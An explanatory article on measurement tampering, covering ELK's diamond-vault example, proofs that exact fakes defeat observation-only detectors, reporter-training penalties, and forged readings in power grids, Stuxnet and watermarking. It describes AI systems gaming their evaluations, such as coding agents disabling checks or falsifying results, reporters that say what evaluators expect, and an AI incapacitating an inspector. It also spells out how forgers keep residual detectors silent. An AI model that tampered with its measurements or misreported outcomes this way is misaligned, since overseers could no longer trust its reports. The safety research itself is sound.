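# Sensor tampering that leaves the observation looking normal

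## Sensors, predictors and four places to look for tampering

Measurement tampering means causing measurements to show a good outcome that did not occur. For example, suppose a guard watches a diamond in a vault through a camera. A thief fixes a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens and steals the stone. The guard wants the diamond to be safe but sees only the camera image, which still looks normal.

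An AI system can also tamper with the measurements used to grade its own work. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) traces the risk to the way developers train these systems. Some goals are easy to check directly, such as winning a game or producing a valid proof. When a goal is harder to check, developers reward indirect signs of success, such as a program passing its tests or users spending a long time on a website. A system can then earn the reward by manipulating those signs, for instance by altering the tests so that they pass. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites cases in which coding agents have already disabled checks, leaked answers or falsified intermediate results.

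Whatever the sensors report is the *observation*: a camera image, a meter reading, a test result. The *outcome* is the state of affairs that people care about, here whether the diamond is still in the vault. Honest observations of a safe diamond are not all alike. The lamps flicker, dust drifts past, and the camera's chip adds its own noise, so honest recordings form a distribution, a spread of possible recordings in which some are common and others rare. An *exact fake* is a tampered observation that comes from this same distribution. If o stands for any possible recording, then

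P(o | diamond stolen, sensors tampered with) = P(o | diamond safe, sensors honest).

That standard is hard to meet. A still photograph fails it if honest footage flickers, and a minute of good footage played on a loop fails it because honest footage does not repeat. With several sensors, the fake must also reproduce the relations between their readings. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI safety theory, points out that the image of a diamond is a pattern of millions of pixels, that cameras at different angles show consistent views, and that the diamond keeps its position and shape over time. A fake would have to reproduce all of this. Real forgeries vary in how close they come to being exact.

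### Choosing plans by what the sensors will show

Suppose the vault has so many locks, shutters and motors that no guard can work out which sequence of moves will keep a thief out. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider letting a machine choose. The machine is built around a *predictor*, a model that takes a situation and a plan of action and predicts what the sensors will show. In *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, a later post on the same problem, the predictor takes in video from the vault and a plan for the vault's machinery and returns future video frames, and a planner looks for plans whose predicted frames still show a diamond at the end.

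The engineers train the predictor to forecast sensor readings, even though their goal is to protect the diamond, because those readings accumulate automatically. After each night, they can compare the predictor's forecast frames with the frames the cameras recorded and adjust the predictor to reduce the difference. They have no comparable record of where the diamond was. Someone could go and look, but that person would be another sensor, which a good enough replica would also fool.

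The weakness appears when the planner compares even a few plans. Suppose it gives a plan one point if the last predicted frame shows a diamond in the case, and zero otherwise.

| Plan | Diamond afterwards | Predicted frames | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | stolen | empty case | 0 |
| Close the shutters in time | safe | diamond in case | 1 |
| Let the thief in and hang a picture before the lens | stolen | diamond in case | 1 |

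The planner's score depends only on the predicted frames, so two plans with the same predicted frames must get the same score. The prediction in the third row is correct, because the camera will show a diamond. A better predictor would forecast the picture in front of the lens more accurately, but the tie would remain. If closing the shutters in time is difficult and hanging a picture is easy, a planner that searches through many plans may well find the plan that uses the picture first.

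### Flagging what is unlike the normal examples

Most methods for catching such a plan start with examples known to be normal. The detector fits a description to them and flags whatever lies far from it, which researchers call *out-of-distribution detection*. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up, in which a formula scores each new example and a threshold on that score determines whether the example counts as out-of-distribution.

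When each example is a single number, this is basic statistics. If the brightness of the camera image averages 100 on normal nights, with a standard deviation of 5, a night at 104 is unremarkable, but a night at 130 is six standard deviations above average.

With several numbers the detector also has to take account of how they move together. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, give the standard recipe. From the normal examples the detector computes the mean m and the covariance matrix C, a table that records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. The squared *Mahalanobis distance* of a new example x is then

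d² = (x − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − m).

Multiplying by the inverse of C shrinks differences in directions where normal examples vary a lot and enlarges them where normal examples hardly vary. For example, suppose two cameras in the same vault each report brightness in standard deviations from their own average. The same lamps light both views, so the two readings have a correlation of 0.9. On a night when both cameras read 2, d² is about 4.2. On a night when one reads 2 and the other −2, d² is 80. Each camera's reading is equally unusual on both nights, but the second night's combination almost never occurs in normal examples. Müller and Hein note that evaluators typically set the threshold so that 95% of normal examples pass. Their method is for networks that sort images into classes, so it keeps a separate mean for each class and uses the distance to the nearest one.

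### What a detector can examine

In this recipe, the numbers in x can describe the observation, the predictor's input, or the predictor's internal state. A detector can also examine how an output was produced instead of measuring distances.

An *observation-level detector* uses only the sensor readings. In the vault, it could flag a shadow in the photograph whose direction doesn't match the position of the lamps.

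An *input-level detector* examines the predictor's input, which consists of the situation and the plan. It could flag the picture plan because no plan among the normal examples moved anything close to the camera. The input can also include sensor readings, which makes it easy to confuse with the observation, but these readings come earlier. A reader commenting on *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* points out that readings *after* the tampering can match untampered ones perfectly, even though earlier readings gave the predictor grounds to expect the tampering. For example, frames of a thief carrying a picture towards the camera are part of the input, and the later frames, which show a diamond, are the observation.

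An *activation-level detector* examines the numbers that the predictor computes internally. A neural network calculates in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes the new list to the next layer. Suppose a layer receives the numbers 0.5 and 0.2. A unit with weights 2 and −1 computes 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. A neighbouring unit with weights −3 and 1 computes −1.3, which the rule turns into 0. The pair (0.8, 0) is this layer's *activations* for that input. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with the input. In one of the image networks that Müller and Hein studied, the last list before the output has 1,024 numbers, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point, or vector, in 1,024-dimensional space. The Mahalanobis distance works there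 just as it does for two cameras.

In the vault, an activation-level detector could register that the picture plan puts the predictor into an internal state far from its states on ordinary nights. That distance depends on what the predictor has learned to represent, so it doesn't exactly measure how unusual the plan itself is. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned only to tell cats from dogs. It may confidently label an airplane as one of the two if the airplane has the features that separate them.

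A *route-level detector* tests whether an observation or prediction was produced by its usual chain of causes, or route. On an ordinary night, light travels from the lamp to the diamond and on to the lens, and a predictor that models the room may contain a matching chain, from "the diamond is in the case" to "the image shows a diamond". Under the picture plan, the image comes from the photograph instead, and a route-level detector could detect that the predicted image no longer depends on where the diamond is. For neural networks, this task is called *mechanistic anomaly detection*. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) defines it as deciding whether an output arose from the mechanisms at work on a set of trusted examples or from mechanisms absent there. ARC notes that a model may handle an odd input in the ordinary way, or an innocuous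 input in an odd way.

These detectors also differ in what they require. Checking observations requires recordings but no predictor, while working at the activation or route level requires access to the network's internals. But a detector that works on the plan or on the predictor's internals can vet a plan before anyone carries it out. Roger and colleagues make this point about their own techniques, none of which needs the final measurements.

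### Trusted examples, fake positives and AUROC

All of these detectors need examples of normality. Roger and colleagues call the examples known to contain no tampering the *trusted set*. In these examples, the measurements always match the outcome. For the vault, the trusted set might hold the nights on which the guards wrote the plan themselves and understood every step. It also includes failures, such as a night when the diamond vanished and the camera showed an empty case. The *untrusted set* covers a wider range of plans, including ones that nobody fully understands. Some plans in this set involve tampering, but nobody knows which. Roger and colleagues expect this division to arise naturally when developers first train a system to imitate human demonstrations and later let it optimise for reward, because people can follow what the system does in the first phase but may lose track in the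 second.

Within the untrusted set, a *real positive* is an example where every measurement and the outcome are good. A *fake positive* is an example where every measurement is good but the outcome is bad, like the night of the photograph. These terms describe the examples themselves, so Roger and colleagues avoid "true positive" and "false positive", which describe a detector's classifications.

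They judge detectors on these two groups alone and ignore every case with a bad reading. Mistaking a safe diamond for a stolen one leads to a needless search, but when a stolen diamond looks safe, the diamond is lost. If the system learns from its results, it is also rewarded for the plan that lost the diamond.

They use the *AUROC*, the chance that a detector ranks a random real positive and a random fake positive in the right order. Suppose a detector, whose higher scores mean "more likely to be real", scores three real positives at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two fake positives at 0.6 and 0.2. It ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

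| | Fake, 0.6 | Fake, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Real, 0.9** | right | right |
| **Real, 0.7** | right | right |
| **Real, 0.4** | wrong | right |

Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a correct pair. A detector that guesses scores 0.5 on average, one that puts every real positive above every fake scores 1, and one that gets every pair backwards scores 0. Li and colleagues found a value close to guessing when they trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance between activations told the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

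AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic". The receiver operating characteristic is a curve that plots the share of real positives a detector accepts against the share of fakes it accepts, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. For the five scores above, the area under the curve is again 5/6.

The AUROC covers all thresholds at once, so it doesn't show which one to choose. At a threshold of 0.3, this detector passes all three real positives and one of the two fakes. At 0.65, it stops both fakes but also one of the real positives. How much that matters depends on how rare tampering is, which the AUROC doesn't take into account. If the same detector monitored 3,000 honest nights and two thefts, with scores in the same proportions, its AUROC would still be 0.83, and a threshold of 0.65 would catch both thefts but raise a thousand false alarms.

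## The diamond in the vault: why an exact fake cannot be caught from the observation

The guarded diamond comes from the SmartVault, a thought experiment by Christiano and colleagues. An AI system operates the vault's *actuators* (its locks, shutters and motors) and uses the predictor to forecast the video for each sequence of actions it considers. A human judge watches some of these forecasts and says which ones look good. The engineers train another model to predict the judge's verdicts, and the system carries out the sequence with the best predicted verdict.

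The judge can follow some sequences step by step, but many are too complicated. It can evaluate those only from the video, so it approves a sequence that uses a replica of the diamond or a picture in front of the lens.

Christiano and colleagues want the judge to be able to ask whether the video shows what is really happening. They reason that the predictor must in some sense contain this information, since it could hardly forecast the view from a blocked camera without accounting for the blockage. So they add a second output to the predictor, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. They call the problem of getting honest answers from it *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

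### Two reporters that fit the same answers

To train the reporter, the engineers need questions to which they know the answers. They can let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow its plans and easily spot its attempts at tampering. People label what happened each time, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels. The engineers then hope that the reporter will also answer correctly about plans that nobody can follow.

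Christiano and colleagues test this hope on a simple model of how the predictor and the judge reason. Each uses a *Bayes net*, a diagram whose nodes stand for facts about the world and whose arrows show which facts depend on which. Given some of the facts, one can calculate probabilities for the rest. Both nets have nodes for the video, but their other nodes may be quite different. The judge's net might have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's might have a separate node for what is at each point in space.

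The engineers want the reporter to be a *direct translator*, which searches the predictor's nodes for where the diamond is and converts that into one of the judge's values. But training could instead produce a *human simulator*, which uses only the actions and the video, including the forecast part, to work out what a person would conclude from them.

| What happens | Forecast video | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
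|---|---|---|---|
| Shutters stop the thief | diamond | yes | yes |
| Thief takes the diamond openly | empty case | no | no |
| Thief hangs a crooked picture | diamond, with the picture's edge in view | no | no |
| Thief hangs a perfect picture | diamond | no | yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, and the training examples don't include it, because people labelled only cases they could understand. Both reporters answer correctly in every other row. Labelling mistakes would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them, while the direct translator is penalized for each one.

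Better labels help less than one might expect. Suppose a trusted person runs the vault, tries to fool the other observers, and then labels the result. The camera's software has a hundred flaws. This operator exploits number 9, but an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the case wrong. But a reporter that simulates a more patient observer, who checks all hundred flaws, gets it right, so it fits the new labels as well as the direct translator does. It fails later, when the AI finds an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

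### Why no rule for judging the recording can work

The human simulator receives the list of actions as well as the video, but if people can learn nothing from the actions, its verdict depends on the video alone. An observation-level detector also depends only on the video, and an exact fake defeats every rule that does.

Take the nights on which the camera shows a diamond, some honest and some tampered. Let o be a recording, and let f(o) be the probability that the detector flags it. For a detector that always treats the same recording the same way, f(o) is either 0 or 1. Then

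false alarm rate = Σ f(o) · P(o | diamond safe, sensors honest)

detection rate = Σ f(o) · P(o | diamond stolen, sensors tampered with),

where both sums run over all possible recordings. An exact fake makes the two probabilities equal for every o, so the sums agree term by term. For example, suppose that 70% of honest recordings show steady light, 25% show a flicker and 5% show drifting dust, and that the fake has the same proportions. A detector that flags every flicker and half of the dusty recordings will flag 27.5% of honest nights and 27.5% of thefts.

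A detector that scores recordings does no better than one that flags them. If we draw one honest and one tampered recording at random, their scores come from the same distribution. The honest one therefore ranks higher exactly as often as the tampered one, so the AUROC is 0.5.

The recording doesn't even justify a change of opinion. By Bayes' rule,

odds of tampering after seeing o = odds before × P(o | tampered) / P(o | honest),

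and for an exact fake the ratio is always 1. If tampering affects one in every thousand nights that show a diamond, the probability is 0.1% before the guard watches the recording and 0.1% afterwards. Nothing in the proof depends on how the detector works. The rule could come from a team of forensic experts or from a network trained on a million correctly labelled recordings, since the labels would not correspond to any difference in the recordings.

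### Fakes that are almost exact

In practice, a fake will usually be a little off. The *total variation distance* measures this error as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of observations. If the fake shows steady light 72% of the time, a flicker 25% and dust 3%, its distance from the honest recordings above is 0.02, because steady light is two percentage points too common and no other set of recordings has a larger gap.

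Subtracting one sum from the other gives

detection rate − false alarm rate = Σ f(o) · [P(o | tampered) − P(o | honest)].

The gap between a detector's detection rate and its false alarm rate is largest when it flags exactly those recordings that are more probable with tampering than without. This largest possible gap is the total variation distance between the distributions of recordings with and without tampering. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-generated content, states the same limit in the form of Le Cam's lemma, in which the best possible detector's false alarm rate and miss rate add up to 1 minus this distance.

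At a distance of 0.02, a detector with a false alarm rate of 1% therefore catches at most 3% of thefts. Suppose the detector is run on a million nights that all show a diamond, and a thousand of them involve tampering. It flags at most 30 of the thousand, along with 9,990 of the 999,000 nights without tampering. A flag raises the probability of tampering from 0.1% to at most 30/10,020, or about 0.3%, and the guard makes at least 333 needless searches for each theft found.

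The AUROC has a matching limit. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, prove that no detector can exceed

1/2 + TV − TV²/2,

where TV is the total variation distance. This is the area under a curve that stays TV above the diagonal until it reaches 1. For a distance of 0.02 it comes to 0.5198. They also construct a pair of distributions for which a detector reaches the limit, so nobody can prove a tighter one that holds in general.

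How useful a flag is depends on where the fake differs from honest recordings. In the example with steady light, flagging one steady recording in 70 gives a false alarm rate of 1% and catches only 1.03% of thefts, well below the limit of 3%. A different fake might be exact on 98% of nights, but on the other 2% the picture slips and shows a torn corner, which honest recordings never show. The distance is again 0.02. A detector that flags only torn corners has no false alarms, so each flag proves tampering, but it misses 98% of thefts.

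Repeated sampling can also reveal a small difference. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty et al., 2023) considers a set of observations that has probability p in one distribution and p + δ in the other. Over n independent samples, the expected counts differ by nδ, while the random variation in the count grows only with the square root of n. With δ = 0.02 and p near one half, 2,500 samples give an expected difference of 50 and a standard deviation of about 25. The number of samples needed for reliable detection therefore grows as 1/δ². This helps if one source produced all the samples, such as a camera that has shown the same forged feed for years. A single theft supplies only one recording. If the fake is exact, δ is 0 and no number of recordings is enough.

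*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that these results on text assume a detector with access to both distributions. A guard who has only trusted examples has to guess what the fakes look like, and will usually do worse than the limits allow. The argument in *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* that detection is always possible assumes a minimum distance between generated and real content. That assumption may be reasonable for today's image generators, but it doesn't hold for an exact fake.

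### What the proof leaves open

The proof covers detectors whose only evidence is the recording. If a detector also has other evidence e, the relevant distributions are those of the pair (o, e), which can differ even when the recordings match perfectly.

The plan is one such piece of evidence. Suppose that 1% of plans on nights without tampering bring a flat object close to the lens, compared with 90% on nights with tampering. Such a plan gives a ratio of 90 in Bayes' rule and raises the probability of tampering from 0.1% to about 8%, even though the recording contributes nothing. A reading from another sensor can also raise the probability.

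The predictor's computation may also provide evidence of tampering. Christiano and colleagues note that if their predictor forecasts a diamond *because* a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must appear somewhere in the probabilities it calculates for its nodes. The direct translator reads those nodes, so it can distinguish two nights with identical videos. A detector could also check whether the predictor forecasts the image for the normal reason, that a diamond is in front of the lens.

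The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews 197 contest proposals, one of which tries to use such internal evidence. In its example, a robber raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then tries again in half a second, then in a quarter, and so on. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames, and the camera records nothing odd. The direct translator answers on every attempt that the diamond is gone. The human simulator gives the same answer nine times but changes it on the tenth, although the ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event. Training could therefore penalise a reporter whose answer changes sharply when the predictor's internal state has barely changed.

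This works only if similar events produce similar internal states. A predictor might instead store its picture of the world as something like sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes what it describes. The direct translator's answers would then also change sharply between similar states, and the penalty could favour the wrong reporter.

### More sensors, and sensors held back

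An owner who wants to keep relying on observations can add more sensors. The fake then has to match across all of them, as forged readings must in a power grid or an industrial plant. An extra sensor never reduces the total variation distance, because a detector can always ignore it.

Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools them all. They also consider it dangerous and unstable to need ever more sensors to protect a diamond from one's own security system. Sending someone to look doesn't solve the problem either. In the worst case they consider, the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report.

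In another proposal, the engineers install extra cameras or seismographs but don't ask the predictor to forecast their readings. They show these readings only to the people who label the reporter's training examples. The labels will then be right on some nights when a picture covers the main camera, and a reporter that simulates someone watching only that camera will get those nights wrong.

Christiano's counterexample is a human simulator that predicts what all the sensors will show, including the hidden ones, and then answers as a person with all those readings would. This needn't take much more computation than before. The AI may notice the extra sensors or infer from its owner's past behaviour where they probably are, and when it is unsure whether a sensor exists, it can estimate what that sensor would show. The simulator fits all the improved labels but still gives the wrong answer when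 a plan produces false readings on every sensor at once.

The counterexample assumes that the AI can learn of the hidden sensors. If all its training data predate the sensors and contain no hint of them, there is no particular reason to expect its plans to fool them, and a hidden camera could show the owner that the diamond is gone. But this protection weakens each time the engineers change the system in response to the hidden readings, because they are then selecting for systems that do well on those readings.

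Investigating afterwards, for instance by X-raying the room, runs into a similar difficulty. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists situations that a solution has to handle. In one of them, the tampering has disconnected the cameras and actuators from the world and connected them to a simulation that convinces people, so no later action reveals anything wrong.

Tampering is not always easier to expose in a room where it has happened than to fabricate in one where it hasn't, so comparing the difficulty of the two can make a room with more tampering look safer. Suppose an AI that spends 10N + 100 steps on tampering leaves a room in which exposing it takes N steps. After 200 steps of tampering, exposing it takes 10 steps. After 2,100 steps, exposing it takes 200, and in that time the AI could have tampered with an honest room from scratch and produced equally alarming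 evidence.

### An impossibility theorem about training

The direct translator would escape these problems, but Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a broad class of training methods can't be guaranteed to produce it.

They describe the world with a *causal influence diagram*, a Bayes net with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. The agent's decision is its answer to a question about some variable, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. An *evaluator* forms its own best guess about that variable, and the agent earns 1 if its answer matches the guess and 0 otherwise. The agent is *honest* if it always gives the most probable answer according to its own model of the world, given what it observes. It is an *evaluation simulator*, a generalised version of the human simulator, if it gives the evaluator's best guess.

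The environment can change, for example when a sensor jams or a new kind of thief appears, and each version is called a *distribution*. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if its answers earn the highest possible expected reward on each one. A training strategy is *indifferent* between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either.

The theorem concerns a strategy whose reward follows the evaluator's best guess. It supposes that

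- the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions,
- it does make mistakes on at least one distribution outside them, and
- the strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions.

Then the strategy may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares two goals. The first is to give the answer that is most probably true, and the second is to agree with the evaluator. As long as the evaluator is right, the same answers are best for both. An agent that pursues the second goal with perfect skill everywhere therefore also does as well as possible by the first goal on the training distributions, so it counts as robustly capable, and an indifferent strategy may produce it. When the evaluator makes a mistake on a new distribution, this agent repeats the mistake.

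Several assumptions make the developers' task easier than it would be in practice. The agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so there is no doubt about what "the diamond is in the vault" means to the agent. The agent never misreads its own observations, and the evaluator reasons with a correct model of the world. The guarantee fails even under these conditions. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the agent can learn to predict them, *every* robustly capable agent is dishonest. This second theorem needs further technical conditions, among them that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward.

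For an evaluator that is always right in training, the theorem shows only that the strategy *may* produce the wrong agent, not how likely that is. The result also depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. A real training method might reliably favour honest agents for reasons unrelated to reward, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply.

The theorem also addresses a different problem from the proof about exact fakes. That proof considers two nights with the same recording and shows that no detector using only the recording can tell them apart. The theorem compares two agents that earn the same reward in training. An exact fake leaves no information about the theft in the recording, but an evaluation simulator may have that information in its model of the world and still give the evaluator's answer. If training happened to produce an honest agent, it could catch an exact fake given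 enough evidence beyond the recording. The theorem also applies to clumsy fakes. If the evaluator overlooks a torn corner in plain view, the agent may leave it out of its answer too.

### Making training prefer the direct translator

The Alignment Research Center suspected from the start that better data would not be enough, and that training would have to reward something about the reporter's internal structure. Christiano and colleagues examine several ways to do this, each of which adds a penalty meant to fall more heavily on the human simulator. For each, they describe a world in which the penalty fails.

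Penalising complexity could favour the direct translator over the human simulator, but it may stop doing so as predictors grow. The simulator has to contain an entire model of human reasoning, while the translator only has to find a few concepts in the predictor's net. But the model of human reasoning stays the same size as predictors grow, and if the predictor models individual atoms, the instructions for finding a diamond among them could be longer than that model.

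A penalty on computing time is more promising, because the direct translator can reuse the predictor's inference, while the human simulator has to carry out its own. But the simulator may still be faster if the training questions require only inferences that are easy from a human point of view. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a clever choice of questions could prevent this.

They also consider penalising a reporter for relying on late steps in the predictor's calculation. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond, whereas the simulator seems to need the finished video. The exception is when the robber first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond, then takes the real one only if nobody can notice. Once the robber controls the camera, what the judge will believe is settled but whether the theft will happen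 is not, so the simulator can answer "safe" at once.

Some contest entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary between situations that produce the same video, as the direct translator's do. The Alignment Research Center replies that a human simulator can vary its answers too, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possible worlds a person would consider consistent with the video.

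Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, instead tell the model during training how reliable its evaluator is. In one small experiment, a language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct, and part of the reward was for agreeing with wrong answers. Each prompt included a label for how strongly the evaluator favoured agreement. After training, the researchers used a new label, for an evaluator who gave no credit for agreeing with wrong answers. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs; the model learned to follow the label in six of them and did not in the other three.

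In a second experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted texts labelled by slant and then asked it for unbiased ones. 64.8% of its responses were even-handed, up from 49.8% without labels, though the figure for the original model was 82.0% before this training. Both experiments show that describing a better evaluator can change a model's answers. For the vault, the description would have to make the model use the direct translator rather than simulate a more careful judge watching the same video. An addition problem can't show which the model is doing, because a careful judge of one-digit sums already knows the right answer.

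## Forged readings in power grids and industrial plants

Control engineers have studied forged sensor readings since at least 2009. The forger is usually a human intruder who wants to damage a machine or mislead its operators, and the observations are numbers such as voltages, pressures and water levels. In these simpler settings, engineers can specify exactly what a forger must do to escape detection.

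### Checking the meters against each other

The control centre of a power grid receives readings from meters at substations and along the lines. It uses these readings to calculate the state of the grid, a procedure called *state estimation*. There are usually more meters than unknown quantities, so the readings have to agree with each other. The *residual* is the gap between the readings and the values that the estimate implies, and a large residual raises an alarm.

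For example, suppose three meters should read x, x and 2x, where x is a single unknown quantity. If the meters are equally accurate, the least-squares estimate of x from readings z₁, z₂ and z₃ is (z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃)/6. Now suppose x should be 15 but has fallen to 10, and a forger wants to hide the drop.

| Case | Readings | Estimate of x | Residuals | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest meters | 10, 10, 20 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
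| Third meter broken | 10, 10, 30 | 13.3 | −3.3, −3.3, 3.3 | 5.8 |
| All three forged | 15, 15, 30 | 15 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First meter protected, others forged | 10, 15, 30 | 14.2 | −4.2, 0.8, 1.7 | 4.6 |

The size is the square root of the sum of the squared residuals. Real meters make small errors, so the alarm needs a threshold above zero. If each meter's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, a threshold of 1.22 gives a false alarm rate of 5%. The broken meter and the incomplete forgery both exceed it easily, but the complete forgery leaves no residual.

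The forgery still works despite meter errors if the forger adds to the live readings instead of replacing them. Suppose the unaltered readings are 10.3, 9.8 and 20.1, which give an estimate of 10.05 and residuals of 0.25, −0.25 and 0. Adding 5, 5 and 10 raises the estimate to 15.05 and leaves all three residuals unchanged.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, prove the general result. They write the readings as

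z = Hx + e,

where x is now a list of unknown quantities, e is the list of meter errors, and the matrix H describes how each meter depends on each unknown. In the example, H is the column (1, 1, 2). If the forger adds a = Hc to the readings, for any list of numbers c, the estimate x̂ moves by exactly c. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is the old one. Readings that would have passed the test without the forgery therefore still pass with it.

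Protecting the first meter prevents the forgery in the example because the forger would have to add c to that meter's reading, and if the reading can't be changed, c must be zero. A grid has many unknowns, and each meter depends on only a few of them, so protecting a single meter rules out few forgeries. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that forging one chosen quantity usually required control of only 10 meters. To rule out every forgery of this kind, the protected meters must determine the whole state by themselves, which takes at least as many meters as there are unknowns.

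The forger also needs to know H, which depends on which lines are in service, changes with daily maintenance, and is normally available only inside the control centre. The theorem assumes a linear model, which becomes less accurate in large grids. Liu and colleagues note that experienced operators might notice something odd that the residual test misses, such as a quantity jumping from 10 to 15 for no apparent reason.

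### Forgeries that last

In a factory or a waterworks, the software also predicts each reading from earlier readings and from the commands it has sent to pumps and valves. The residual is the difference between the reading and the prediction. Sui, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks*, compare the residual under attack with what it would have been without the attack. They call an attack *stealthy* if the two always differ by less than some fixed bound, and *strictly stealthy* if they never differ.

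An intruder who knows the plant's model and controls all its commands and readings can keep the readings looking normal by subtracting the effect of the harmful commands from them. Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli (2022) point out in *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* that in a linear plant the forged readings then have exactly the same probability distribution as normal ones. Because the fake is exact, the proof given for the diamond applies here too.

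Less careful forgers can be caught because their readings trigger too few false alarms. If a forger keeps every residual below the alarm threshold, the detector never goes off, but a detector with a 5% false alarm rate would normally have only a 0.6% chance of staying silent through a hundred tests. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) therefore studies *hidden* attacks, which keep the alarm rate at its usual level. These may still change the distribution of the residuals in ways that a different test could find. Grid readings forged with neural networks, for example, contain too little noise, and *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) looks for this flaw.

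### Stuxnet's recording

Replaying old readings requires no model of the plant. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malware designed to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses an early version that raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. Before interfering with the process, the malware recorded 21 seconds of sensor values. It then replayed them in a loop throughout the attack, so the control room's screens and any alarm software received normal values. The plant's own control program received the recording too and kept running, but its commands no longer had any effect.

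McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues analysed this version for the security company Symantec in *Stuxnet 0.5*. They found that the recording consisted of 21 snapshots taken one second apart, but they could not tell whether the attack had succeeded.

Like the looped footage of the vault, this recording could be detected because it repeated. A program that compared each reading with the one from 21 seconds earlier would have found them identical. But the operators had no reason to run such a check, and the values looked ordinary on a screen.

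A later version of Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges' rotors. It suspended the control program, so the speeds stored in the controller's memory stopped updating. Because the rotors normally turn at a constant speed, the frozen values matched normal operation. Many accounts say that this version also replayed recorded readings, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about the malware. The attack slowed the rotors from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 120 and then brought them back up. Langner thinks that experienced staff could have heard this if they had taken off their ear protectors.

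### A secret signal in the commands

Since a replay shows how the plant behaved earlier, defenders can expose it by making the plant do something new. In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed that the controller add a small, secret, random signal to its commands and check that the readings respond to it. *Physical Authentication of Control Systems* (Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2015) presents this *physical watermark* as a way to detect counterfeit sensor readings. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues) compares the signal to a nonce, a random number that one computer sends another to make sure that the reply is new.

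*On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes a simple form of the test. Take a plant with one meter, which shows how far a water level is from its target, and suppose that

next reading = a × current reading + command + disturbance,

where a is a known constant. The controller subtracts the first two terms from the next reading, and what remains is the residual. In normal operation this equals the disturbance.

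During a replay without a watermark, the controller calculates its command from the recorded reading, so it gives the same command as it did when that reading was new. Apart from a possible jump at the start of the replay, the residual therefore equals the old disturbance, which has the normal distribution. With a watermark, the recorded readings contain the response to the old secret signal, but the controller subtracts the new one:

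residual during replay = old disturbance + old signal − new signal.

If the disturbance has variance 1 and the signal has variance s, the variance of the residual rises from 1 to 1 + 2s. But the signal also disturbs the real water level, which multiplies the level's average squared distance from its target by 1 + s. The table shows the trade-off for normally distributed disturbances and signals, with a detector that sums the squared residuals and has a false alarm rate of 5%.

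| Variance of signal | Increase in squared distance from target | Replays caught within 10 readings | Replays caught within 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 5% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 27% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 52% | 99.9% |

A detector can do better by also checking how the residual varies with the new signal, since during a replay the residual tends to be low when the signal is high.

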